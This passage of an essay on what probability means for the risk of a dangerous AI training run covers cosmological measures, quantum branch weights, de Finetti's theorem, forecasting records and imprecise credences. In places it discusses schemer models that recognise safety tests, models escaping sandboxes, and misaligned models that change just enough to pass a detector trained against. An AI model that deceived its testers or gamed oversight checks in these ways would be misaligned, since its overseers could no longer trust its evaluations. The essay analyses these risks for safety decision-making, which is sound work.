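Some cosmologists have tried to repair the measure. Gibbons and Turok treat universes as identical if they are so flat that observation could not distinguish them, which makes the total finite. Gryb (2025), in *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time*, argues that the overall size of the universe has no empirical content and should not affect how we count possibilities. *Entropy and the Typicality of Universes* (2015) also avoids the infinite total, but it still needs a "basic statistical assumption" about how likely each solution is to be the real one, because a finite measure makes the division possible but does not make the result a probability.

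Frequencies across many universes would still depend on a choice of measure. In eternal inflation, new regions of the universe keep forming without end, so almost any kind of event happens infinitely often. According to *Bayesian Reasoning in Eternal Inflation* (2022), comparing how often different events happen then requires a cut-off, and different cut-offs amount to different prior beliefs about matters such as how long inflation had lasted before our own region formed.

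Physicists successfully use the Liouville measure for a box of gas, but they can't do the same for the universe. Schiffrin and Wald insist that the measure works for gases because of how gases behave, not because of indifference between possibilities we know nothing about, since "nothing can be derived from ignorance". For suitable systems, a theorem by George Birkhoff implies that, from almost any starting state, the share of time the system spends in a region of phase space is proportional to the region's measure. If the states with some property make up 5% of the total measure, somebody who looks at random moments will find the property 5% of the time.

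A gas would need far longer than the age of the universe to explore a representative part of its phase space. But its molecules soon collide and cross the box, and after much longer than that, the gas has lost almost all trace of how it was prepared. This process, called equilibration, is missing in cosmology for three reasons. The phase space has infinite measure, so no universe could explore a representative part of it. The largest structures change on timescales comparable to the age of the universe, so they still carry traces of how they began. And the expansion of the universe keeps changing the conditions under which everything else evolves.

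Without equilibration, Schiffrin and Wald see only one way to justify the measure, which is to postulate that the initial conditions were drawn at random according to that measure. They call this an unsupported hypothesis.

In this respect, configurations are more like the universe than like the gas. A pseudorandom generator scrambles seeds roughly as collisions scramble the history of a gas, but nothing comparable happens to an AI company's decisions. Each run builds on the last, budgets grow, and an early choice of architecture may still shape what the company does years later. We can't assume that companies spend time in each region of the space of configurations in proportion to its size, and it isn't clear what "size" would mean in that space.

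McCoy (2017) argues in *The implementation, interpretation, and justification of likelihoods in cosmology* that any randomness in the history of the universe must lie in its initial conditions, because the laws of general relativity are essentially deterministic. Our universe would then be the result of a single random trial, and any measure that gives it some weight would fit the evidence, including one that gives it all the weight. McCoy allows that a well-supported theory of how the universe began could change this. *Multiverses and physical cosmology* similarly argues that the measure over a collection of universes remains uncertain unless we know the mechanism that creates them.

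The parallel between cosmology and a training run is close but imperfect. If the staff choose the lenient scheme, their choice is compatible with w = 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. But cosmologists have no other universes to look at, whereas we can look at how other laboratories chose between similar schemes and at what these staff said and did last year. Such evidence makes some values of w more reasonable than others. It doesn't show that w had a correct value before the staff decided, and it again raises the question of which earlier choices are relevant.

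### Chances without sampling

The best-system account rejects step 3, the claim that only a process that draws the possibilities can fix their weights. On this account, chances belong to the best summary of everything that happens, so no such process is needed. Loewer says, in a passage McCoy quotes, that it makes no sense to talk about the actual frequency of the universe's initial conditions. His Mentaculus includes a distribution over them because of what it adds to the summary.

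This reply is coherent, but w may still have no value. The decisions of a few laboratories about reward schemes are a tiny part of history, so the best short summary of history may contain no rule about them, or several rules may do equally well.

The Mentaculus would assign w a value, but it needs the kind of measure that has caused cosmologists trouble. *New Difficulties for the Past Hypothesis* (2020) lists requirements for such a measure, including that it be precise, give unambiguous results, and not change under transformations that make no physical difference. The paper argues that the Liouville measure fails the last requirement, because rescaling the entire universe in a certain way changes the measure but nothing that anyone could observe.

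A defender could reply that the size of the universe has no bearing on the choice of a reward scheme. Once we take the present large-scale state of the Earth as given, perhaps every reasonable cut-off leads to the same w. That seems physically plausible to me, though nobody has shown it. Even so, the laboratory could not calculate w and would have to guess it from the evidence about people that it had at the start.

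### Agreement between measures

Step 5 is an empirical claim, and it is sometimes false. P(D) always lies between the lowest and the highest seed probability among the configurations that the staff might choose. If the lenient scheme led to D with 6% of seeds and the strict one with 4%, then P(D) would be between 4% and 6% for every w, so the choice of w would make little difference. Similarly, all reasonably smooth distributions of speeds for the wheel of fortune give nearly the same probability of red.

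Whether this helps with a real run depends on how much P(D | c) varies across the available options. The evidence so far is discouraging, because emergent misalignment seems to be highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. We also have to check agreement case by case, as the example of inflation shows. If we apply either cut-off at a fixed maximum size and rescale the total to 1, the measure meets Hubert's condition of absolute continuity, yet inflation is typical under the early cut-off and very rare under the late one.

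### Weights from quantum theory

A physicist might reject step 2 and say that a physical process does draw the staff's decisions at random. People's brains are physical systems, and quantum theory assigns weights to the different ways such systems can develop. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (2012) argues this for an ordinary coin toss. The timing of nerve signals varies by about a millisecond, and the paper estimates that quantum fluctuations, once amplified, are enough to make the result of the toss effectively a quantum measurement. If so, the same may be true of a close decision in a meeting.

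The weights are easiest to describe in the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s. On this view the quantum state of the world evolves deterministically, and a measurement with two possible results produces a branch for each result. Every branch has an amplitude, a number whose squared size is the branch's weight. The weights add to 1 and match the probabilities in textbook quantum mechanics. Starting from the present state of the world, w would be the total weight of the future branches in which the staff choose the lenient scheme. Someone who thinks only one result ever happens can treat the same numbers as ordinary chances.

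Counting branches is not a workable alternative to weighting them. *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014) explains that there is generally no definite number of branches, whereas the total weight of those with a given result is well defined. Even in an idealised case with a definite number, counting can give the wrong probability. Suppose a measurement gives "up" or "down" with equal weight, and the experimenter makes a second such measurement only after "up". Only one of the three resulting branches has "down" as its first result, so counting gives that result a probability of 1/3, although its weight is 1/2.

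This reply does provide a measure that nobody chose, but the weights may be close to 0 or 1 even when we are very unsure what will happen. When people who discuss AI risk argued about this online, one gave the example of a program that returns 62 when the right answer is 63. If the cause is a bug, the program returns 62 in practically every branch. A user who is unsure beforehand what it will return is uncertain about the program, not the branches. Another participant pointed out that some branches would still differ. If stray particles flip a given bit with probability 10^(−12), and a wrong result requires 200 independent flips, that result still occurs in branches with a total weight of 10^(−2400).

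The same goes for a sealed training run on reliable hardware once somebody has typed in the seed. Suppose an engineer is 30% confident that D has a branch weight of 0.999999, and 70% confident that the weight is 0.000001. Her credence in D should be very close to 0.30, but 0.30 is not D's branch weight in either case. If she mistakes it for one, she will think the run turns out well in 70% of futures, when it may turn out well in almost all of them or almost none.

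It is less clear how extreme the weights are before the staff have decided. In another exchange, one participant thought that the outcome of AI development is probably settled by now in nearly all branches, though we don't know which way. He guessed that if AI kills everyone, the branches in which the same people survive have a total weight far below 2^(−75) (about 3 × 10^(−23)). His critics thought this was much too small, because tiny accidents determine who is conceived and who falls ill and when, and a single person's work might affect the outcome. They argued that if one researcher's existence lowers the risk by even one in ten billion, quantum events that prevented her birth must have changed the outcome in far more than 2^(−75) of cases. He accepted that such accidents can change a great deal over decades, but was unsure about shorter periods.

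The critics' argument seems right over periods of decades. For a run that starts next Monday, small accidents have much less time to grow, so w may already be close to 0 or 1. The developer doesn't know which, so they need a credence about the value of w, and quantum theory doesn't provide that credence.

If every outcome happens in some branch, it is also not obvious what an observer who knows the whole quantum state could be uncertain about, as *The Everett Interpretation* (2021) acknowledges. In place of uncertainty, *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* proposes a rule that people should care about their future branches in proportion to the branches' weights. *One world versus many* (2009) rejects attempts to recover uncertainty by analysing how people in a branching world would talk and feel. A developer who thinks there is only one outcome avoids this dispute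 but, like propensity theorists, must explain why a physical chance should guide her expectations.

### A set of measures

The remaining option is to accept that nothing singles out one value of w, and to deny step 6, that a probability has to be a single number. If the evidence rules out only values of w below 0.1 and above 0.9, we can keep all the others and report that P(D) lies between 0.108 and 0.812. This range is called an imprecise probability, and it is no more precise than the laboratory's evidence supports.

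The limits on w still need a justification. Without limits, the range widens to 0.02–0.90, and a set that includes both cut-offs for inflation runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1, which is too wide to be of much use. Whether a range is enough to make a decision also depends on the laboratory's threshold. A laboratory that would cancel any run with a P(D) above 1% can cancel this one without knowing w, because every value in the set is above 1%. If its threshold is 20%, some values in the set are below it and others are above it, so the laboratory needs a further rule to decide whether to go ahead.

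## Probability as justified degree of belief

A developer can be more or less confident that the run will end in D even if nothing in the world fixes how likely the staff are to choose the lenient reward scheme. In that case there is no chance for her number to match, so it needs another justification. Her credences must at least be coherent, which means that they obey the probability axioms.

### Bets and accuracy

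Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed this view of probability in the 1920s and 1930s, measured a person's credences by the bets she would accept. Suppose an engineer has a credence of 0.05 in D and 0.90 in not-D. She then regards $5 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if D happens, and $90 as a fair price for one that pays $100 if it doesn't. If she sells both tickets at these prices, she receives $95 and pays out $100 whether or not D happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. If her credences added up to more than 1, she would lose by buying both tickets.

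Nobody can make a Dutch book against coherent credences. Each bet at the engineer's prices has an expected profit of zero by her own probabilities, so any combination of these bets does too. A combination that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected profit.

Bets on D have a practical problem, since nobody can settle a bet on whether a model is a schemer if no test can tell. An argument from accuracy, which the philosopher James Joyce developed in the 1990s, avoids this. Give each credence a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the truth, where the truth is 1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't. The engineer's total penalty is

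- 0.95² + 0.90² = 1.7125 if D happens,
- 0.05² + 0.10² = 0.0125 if it doesn't.

If she changes her credences to 0.075 and 0.925, which add up to 1, the penalties fall to 1.71125 and 0.01125. The new credences are more accurate whether or not D happens, so she can tell that they are better before she knows the outcome. Every incoherent pair of credences is less accurate in both cases than some coherent pair, which is not true of any coherent pair.

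Both arguments require only coherence, so they leave people free to disagree as widely as Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun do. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, considers it effectively zero.

### How an unknown chance can come out of beliefs

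On this view, it seems to make no sense for an engineer to wonder what the probability of D is, because she could only be wondering about her own opinion. De Finetti found a way to make sense of her question without assuming that chances exist.

Let X(i) be 1 if the i-th run in a series is dangerous and 0 if it is harmless. The series is exchangeable for someone if her credence in any sequence of results depends only on how many runs are dangerous and not on their order. She must, for example, find "dangerous, harmless, harmless" exactly as probable as "harmless, harmless, dangerous". De Finetti's representation theorem concerns a series that could continue without end. If it is exchangeable for her, there is exactly one probability distribution F over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n and every sequence of results with k dangerous runs,

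P(X(1) = x(1), …, X(n) = x(n)) = ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) dF(θ),

where the integral runs from θ = 0 to θ = 1. The expression θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) is the probability of the sequence if each run independently has a chance θ of being dangerous. Her credences are therefore the same as if she believed in such a chance, did not know its value, and spread her confidence over the possible values according to F. Ana, who was 80% confident in a chance of 1% and 20% confident in one of 21%, is an example, with an F that gives weight to only two values. De Finetti would say that her only real commitment is to treat the order of the runs as irrelevant.

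The theorem also explains why people with different opinions can learn from the same runs. If F is uniform, then after k dangerous runs out of n, the credence that the next run will be dangerous is (k + 1)/(n + 2). An engineer with this F starts at 50% and falls to 1/42, or 2.4%, after forty harmless runs. A colleague whose F has the density 19(1 − θ)^18 uses the formula (k + 1)/(n + 20), so she starts at 5% and falls to 1/60, or 1.7%, after the same runs.

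Dawid explains that someone who judges a series exchangeable must be certain that the frequency will approach some limit θ. If she learned θ, she should use it as her probability for each case. But θ need not be a chance that exists before the first case. His example is an urn with one red and one green ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The draws are exchangeable, and the share of red draws approaches a limit that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Yet the probability of red on the first draw is 1/2, and the early draws largely determine the limit.

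A laboratory could work like the urn if each dangerous model left bad examples in the data for later runs and each harmless one left good examples. Its results could have the same joint probabilities as those of a laboratory with a fixed but unknown share of dangerous seeds. De Finetti's theorem applies to both, so it does not show that either laboratory has a fixed chance of D.

### Whether the next run is like the earlier ones

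Runs with the same configuration and freshly drawn seeds are about as exchangeable as any events can be. If the seeds are drawn independently and with equal probability, θ is the fraction of seeds that lead to a dangerous outcome.

Different configurations do not by themselves rule out treating a frontier run and its predecessors as exchangeable. Dawid points out that we can treat a group of students as exchangeable even though we know some are cleverer than others, as long as we can't tell which. An outsider who received an anonymous list of a laboratory's fifty runs, two of them dangerous, could likewise treat the next run as exchangeable with those fifty. With a uniform F, her credence in D would be 3/52, or 5.8%.

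The developer knows too much to do this. If the two dangerous runs were the first two, when the staff were still learning, she may be fairly relaxed about run 51. If they were the last two and also the largest, she should be much more worried. Since the order matters to her, the series isn't exchangeable for her, and the theorem gives her no θ to use for the next run.

She might still judge runs of similar size to be exchangeable. De Finetti allowed for such groups, each with its own θ, but she would then need an opinion about how θ changes with size. For a run larger than any before it, her probability would depend mostly on that opinion. Dawid describes a similar difficulty with Karl, a student about to sit a statistics exam. Karl's failure rate in other exams and other students' failure rate in statistics are both sensible estimates of his risk of failing, and they usually differ. Combining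 them properly takes advanced mathematics even when both the students and the exams are exchangeable.

### Testing the forecaster

A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which she gives a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In Dawid's example, it rains every second day, and a forecaster who says "50%" each evening is calibrated, although she has missed an obvious pattern. We can detect this failure by checking her forecasts for odd-numbered days only. More generally, we can check any subset of days that could have been chosen in advance using only the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays that follow two days of rain.

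Dawid proved in 1982 that any two forecasters who use the same information and pass all such tests must agree more and more closely as the series goes on. This makes good forecasts surprisingly objective without appeal to true chances. It also allows probabilities between 0 and 1 in a deterministic world, because the right forecasts depend on the information available.

But the theorem is about the limit of an endless series. A forecaster could change her forecasts for any finite set of days and still pass every test in the long run, so the theorem doesn't determine any single forecast. Also, no forecasting method is sure to pass the tests whatever the weather does.

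Scoring rules give a grade after any number of forecasts. The Brier score uses the squared penalty from the accuracy argument. If someone's credence is p and she announces q, she should expect a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q = p, so the score rewards honesty. If one engineer forecasts 1% for D, another forecasts 30%, and the run turns out harmless, their penalties are 0.0001 and 0.09. This hardly shows that 30% was unreasonable, since a harmless run was the more probable result on that forecast too. A single outcome refutes a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

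A record of many forecasts is much more informative than a single one. Suppose the first engineer has given a probability of 5% to each of 200 independent events. If she is calibrated, about ten of them should happen, with a standard deviation of about three. If thirty happen, her forecasts are badly calibrated, and others have good reason to distrust her next one.

Dawid's own view of individual risk relies on this kind of test. To assess the risk that a particular prisoner will be violent if released, he would use everything he knew about the man and others like him to decide what odds he would bet at. Other people could then judge from Dawid's forecasting record whether to trust the number. He would not accept a test of how close the number came to the prisoner's objective risk, because he thinks no such risk exists.

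### The dispute over extinction forecasts

The public debate about AI probabilities is mostly about human extinction, for which nobody can have a record. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on such numbers. They start from the political principle that a state that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the release of open AI models, owes them a justification they could not reasonably reject. They examine three ways a forecaster could provide such a justification.

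An inductive estimate is based on similar past cases. Insurers can make one for car accidents, where using different past data might change the answer by 20%. For extinction from AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find no past cases similar enough to be useful. A deductive estimate is based on a reliable theory. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory covers technological progress and politics.

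That leaves subjective estimates, which vary widely. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other questions. The experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, even though they argued for months and could earn money for persuading others.

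Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that we can use track records to decide whom to believe. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same, but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score, we would need about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or a hundred million with a logarithmic one. They conclude that no one can detect a habit of overestimating very small risks.

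This conclusion goes too far. The fault affects only one forecast in a hundred, so overall scores are a poor way to find it, but we can check the low forecasts separately. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 events whose real probability is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were right for each event and the events were independent, the probability that none would happen would be only 0.99^300, or about 5%. A few hundred well-chosen questions would therefore expose the habit. Narayanan and Kapoor could still reply that a good record on other unlikely events is weak evidence that someone's forecasts about AI are accurate.

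The tournament's results support that reply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the 169 participants' forecasts with the outcomes of 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, accuracy on these questions did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk, so the record favours neither the high estimates nor the low ones.

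Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that everybody who makes policy relies on expectations about the future, and that words such as "negligible" only hide how strong those expectations are. Numbers also show how opinion changes. The probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. During those weeks, an article in Foreign Policy called an invasion unlikely, and one in Al Jazeera ruled it out. The invasion began on 24 February. Hickman also notes that Narayanan and Kapoor make a forecast of their own when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and she asks by how much.

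This last point is fair, and a reader had made a similar one under their essay. The example of Ukraine is weaker, because forecasters had seen other wars begin and found out within weeks whether they were right. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, but he and Narayanan do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events. They object that these particular numbers have too little support. Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gave no probabilities and recommended policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient.

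### From extinction to one training run

This argument is much weaker when the forecast is about a single run. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise only the use of forecasts in public policy, and they accept that forecasts may help companies. A developer deciding whether to start a run doesn't have to persuade every reasonable citizen, although a regulator who wanted to stop the run might have to.

Inductive justification is also partly available. Developers have carried out many smaller runs, some of which went wrong. Before each run, their staff can forecast whether the model will try to leave its sandbox, or whether it will show more deception in tests than the previous model did, and they will know the answer within months. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasts about AI milestones because success in forecasting some milestones is evidence of skill in forecasting others.

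Correct forecasts of harmful hidden dispositions, like correct forecasts of extinction, may go unrewarded. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a Metaculus estimate of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, along with a warning that such forecasts are probably too optimistic because nobody will be left to reward a correct prediction of doom. Similarly, if a model is a schemer and no one finds out, the staff will record the run as harmless, and the forecaster who gave scheming the lowest probability will get the best score. A good record then shows only that the forecaster can predict which problems the tests will find.

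### When the evidence leaves the priors standing

Bayesians usually reply to worries about subjective priors that enough evidence will bring people into agreement. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, argues that this fails for AI catastrophe. The essay calls a probability canonical if it is stable across all reasonable scientific frameworks, given the evidence. The probability of a large asteroid impact is canonical because observations of orbits lead everyone towards the same value. The essay claims that theories predicting an AI catastrophe and theories predicting safety fit everything seen so far equally well.

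The argument depends on a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one theory divided by its probability under the other. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Suppose one theory is that the next run will produce a schemer, and the other is that it will produce a harmless model. One engineer gives the schemer theory a probability of 10% and another gives it 90%.

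| Likelihood ratio in favour of the harmless theory | Engineer who starts at 10% | Engineer who starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.2 | 8.5% | 88% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 47% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.9% |

If each uneventful year has a ratio of 1.02, ten such years give a combined ratio of about 1.2, and the engineers' probabilities still differ by almost 80 percentage points.

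According to the essay, averaging over many moderate theories need not reduce the gap, because a change of framework can shift the weight of whole groups of theories at once. This can happen if shorter theories get more weight and each framework has short words for different things. Suppose that one group of theories puts the risk at 80% and another at 1%. A framework that gives the first group 1,000 times the weight of the second yields an average of 79.9%, and one that reverses those weights yields 1.1%.

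New evidence can even increase disagreement. If a new AI model finds many unknown security flaws, someone who expects AI to escape human control may become more worried, while someone who expects governments to react to warnings may become less worried. The essay also argues that a catastrophe such as "permanent loss of humanity's potential" can't be defined precisely enough, since no finite stretch of history shows that a loss is permanent. This problem of definition doesn't arise for a run if D means an escape from the sandbox, because an escape either happens during the run or does not.

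The essay's mathematics shows what follows if the likelihood ratio stays close to 1, but does not show that the ratio must stay there. A critic objected online that ordinary knowledge about algorithms, economics and politics already bears on whether AI will be catastrophic. The essay's author replied that even a great deal of data doesn't help unless it discriminates between the theories. That is correct, but whether the data does so has to be checked case by case.

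One way to get a ratio far from 1 for a training run is to repeat the run with fresh seeds. In the earlier example, the reward scheme led to D with either 90% or 2% of seeds, so a harmless run was 9.8 times as probable (0.98/0.10) if the rate was 2% than if it was 90%. Three harmless runs give a ratio of about 940.

Developers can also put the finished model in a situation where it could misbehave, apparently without being caught. If such a test exposes 80% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones, a clean result is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. An alarm is 0.80/0.05, or 16, times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra provided this kind of evidence, at least about deception the model did not hide, and the company cancelled the release.

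The essay best fits the case of a schemer that recognises tests. Suppose the test catches only 1% of schemers and gives a false alarm for 0.1% of harmless models. A clean result then has a ratio of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01, so it provides almost no evidence that the model is harmless. Ten more tests of the same kind won't help much, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the others. An alarm would still favour scheming by 10 to 1, but alarms would be rare.

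To do better, researchers would need a method that works even if the model knows about it, perhaps by examining its internal activity. They could estimate the method's error rates by training some models to scheme and others not to, then having colleagues who don't know which is which apply it. If it detected 90 of 100 schemers and wrongly flagged 5 of 100 harmless models, a clean result would be about 9.5 times as likely for a harmless model as for a schemer. It is doubtful, however, whether error rates measured on models trained to scheme would apply to models that came to scheme on their own.

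The essay's remedy is for people with rival views to agree in advance on an observable precursor of catastrophe and on which way it should change their minds. A laboratory could go further and ask its optimists and pessimists to write down, before a test, how probable they think each result is if the model is dangerous and if it is harmless. If they can't agree on these numbers, the test will not settle their dispute, and it is better to know that before running it.

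### Giving a range instead of a number

A developer whose evidence doesn't support one number can have an imprecise credence and treat every value in a range as equally acceptable, such as 0.108 to 0.812 for the undecided reward scheme. If a ticket pays $100 when D happens, she would buy it for less than $10.80 and sell it for more than $81.20, and between these prices she need not do either. Unlike a single figure of 46%, the range shows how little she knows. Some defenders of imprecise credences think the range should widen gradually as an event becomes less like anything people have successfully forecast.

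A range can also be an input to a calculation. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, divide survival into four possible barriers to catastrophe: science stalls, humanity bans the research, powerful AI turns out to have acceptable goals, or people can detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a probability of 5% to 25% of working when the earlier ones have failed, the probability that all four fail is between 0.75⁴ and 0.95⁴, or 32% and 81%. (They give the lower figure as 24%, which seems to be a slip.)

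Imprecise credences can lead to bad decisions. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines someone who is offered two bets, one right after the other. The first loses $10 if D happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second wins $15 if D happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. If her credence in D ranges from 0.108 to 0.812, each bet has a positive expected value for some probabilities in the range and a negative one for others, so she may refuse either. But if she refuses both, she gives up a certain profit of $5, which no one with a single credence would do. A defender can reply that she should evaluate the two bets together as a plan, but this adds a rule that isn't part of the range itself.

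A set of priors that is too wide also makes learning impossible. If the developer gives the worse kind of reward scheme an initial weight between 0.1 and 0.9, three harmless runs narrow her range for the next run from 10.8–81.2% to 2.0–2.8%. If she allows every weight strictly between 0 and 1, her range is 2–90% both before and after the three runs, because any value in between still follows from some sufficiently extreme initial weight. She has to exclude the most extreme weights before evidence can narrow her range, so she has to judge which priors are reasonable.

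### Criticising a forecast without a true chance

The physicist Marcus Appleby thinks that such judgments are unavoidable in all statistics. In *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing*, he argues that a probability is a claim about what somebody can reasonably expect, not a physical quantity. A woman who wins a lottery with one ticket out of a million still could not reasonably have expected to win. Similarly, a developer who was certain, without good grounds, that a run would be harmless was not justified, even if the run turned out to be harmless.

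Coherence alone can expose some mistakes. Hickman gives the example of someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which they give a 1% chance of happening. The probability of the attack followed by extinction is then 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated total risk, so at least one of the three estimates has to change.

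A forecast is also suspect if it depends heavily on how the question is asked. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a survey of college graduates in which the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When the researchers mentioned some rare events, such as a death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 15 million. The wording of the question influenced these answers far more than any evidence did, and we can see this without knowing the true probability.

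The blogger also warns against mistaking large probabilities for modesty. Geologists put the probability of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within fifty years at about 1 in 14,000, but someone who knows nothing about volcanoes may think it humble to say 5%. An engineer makes the same mistake if she answers "5%" for every danger she has never thought about, and her answers will soon add up to more than 100%.

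Very low forecasts often come from multiplying the probabilities of several steps. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming six hurdles with a 50% chance of clearing each. He later admitted that this was far too low. A probable reason is that a candidate who clears the early hurdles is more likely to clear the later ones. Safeguards around a training run can be linked in the same way. If each of four safeguards has a 10% chance of failing and they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 0.01%. If a model that gets past the first safeguard has a 50% chance of getting past each of the others, the chance that all four fail is 1.25%, which is 125 times as high.

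Cappelen and colleagues use this kind of breakdown to criticise extreme optimism about AI. Suppose someone is at most 80% confident that powerful AI will never be developed. To put the total risk below 5%, she must be more than 75% confident that humanity would survive if it were developed. She may have good reasons for that confidence, but she has to give them. An engineer who puts D at 0.01% must likewise explain why her safeguards would fail independently.

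None of these criticisms establishes a single correct probability. Appleby compares Alice, who decides that a coin is biased after ten heads in a row, with Bob, who needs fifty. He sees no basis for calling either threshold uniquely correct, but he would call it unreasonable to still believe that a lottery is fair after the same person has won it every week for ten years. Two careful engineers with the same test results could put D at 2% and 8%, and there may be no fact about which of them is right.

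## Decisions that depend on which kind of probability is meant

Ben and Carla, from the earlier example, both put the probability of a dangerous outcome at 5% for the next training run, but they should give different advice about the next ten runs. Ben is certain that each run independently has a 5% chance of a dangerous outcome. Suppose Carla thinks that the configuration settles the outcome for every seed, so there is a 5% probability that all ten runs would be dangerous and a 95% probability that none would. Ana's view is in between. She is 80% confident that the chance is 1% per run and 20% confident that it is 21%.

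| | Next run | Next run, after one safe run | Next run, after nine safe runs | At least one dangerous run in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 5% | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Ana | 5% | 4.3% | 1.6% | 26% |
| Carla | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Ben's 40% chance of at least one dangerous run in ten is 1 − 0.95^10. If the laboratory will do only one run and can learn nothing more beforehand, the three have no reason to disagree about whether to go ahead. All three also expect 0.5 dangerous runs in ten, but Carla thinks either all ten would be dangerous or none would. If every dangerous run costs the same amount of money, they expect the same total cost. But if the first dangerous run ends the company, or does something worse, the ten-run plan is eight times as risky on Ben's view as on Carla's.

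More generally, if a person treats the runs as exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem implies that her probability of at least one dangerous run in n is 1 minus the average of (1 − θ)^n over her distribution for θ, the share of seeds that are dangerous. For a given average θ, this probability is highest when she is certain of θ. Uncertainty about θ therefore makes at least one dangerous run less likely, but makes a long string of them more likely.

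The zeros in Carla's row are correct only if tests always catch a dangerous model. Suppose instead that tests catch a dangerous model half the time and never give a false alarm. After one clean result, her probability that the configuration is dangerous should be 0.025/0.975, or 2.6%. If the tests miss dangerous models independently of one another, ten clean results lower it to about 0.005%. But if the misses have a single cause, so that the tests would catch either all of the dangerous models or none, further clean results leave it at 2.6%.

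### When risks accumulate

A contributor to an AI safety forum argued that if an AI system has a 5% chance of destroying the world in one month, it has about a 95% chance of doing so over five years, since 1 − 0.95^60 is about 0.95. The contributor later retracted this, on the grounds that the calculation works only if the 5% is entirely aleatory. If the 5% is uncertainty about whether the system is safe, running it for longer does not increase the risk.

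Readers found counterexamples in both directions. If chance determines the system's values once, when somebody first switches it on, the 5% is aleatory, but running the system for five years is no more dangerous than running it for one month. If a well-meaning system gives a disastrous answer to 1% of possible questions, and nobody knows which, the uncertainty is epistemic, but someone who asks 100 unrelated questions has a 63% probability of getting at least one disastrous answer. Another reader, who works in software operations, pointed out that most failures happen soon after a new system starts running, so the risk per month need not stay constant.

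How probabilities compound across training runs depends on whether the runs' outcomes are independent. Whether uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic is a separate question, about whether further study could reduce it. The two distinctions tend to coincide for training runs, because each run gets its own seed, while a mistake about the configuration affects every run that uses it.

### Training again after a failed test

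Suppose a finished model fails a safety test. The laboratory could train it further until it passes, or discard it and start again with a new seed. The forum essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues for discarding it. In the essay's example, 90% of the models a developer trains are misaligned, and the test gives the right answer for 90% of models of either kind. If the developer penalises failure during training, a misaligned model may change just enough to pass, so a model that passes is probably still 90% likely to be misaligned. If the developer throws away every model that fails and trains new ones until one passes, the probability that this one is aligned is

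0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

The essay compares this to looking for a French speaker. Asking strangers to translate a sentence works quite well, but announcing the sentence and a prize in advance gives everybody a reason to look up the translation.

One reader objected that the calculation treats the attempts as independent, when either many of a developer's ideas would work or hardly any would. The author agreed that retraining helps only if some ideas work and others do not. New seeds for the same configuration have the same problem. Suppose Ben and Carla use the essay's test on their own runs, where the initial probability of danger is 5%, and the test's errors are independent across models.

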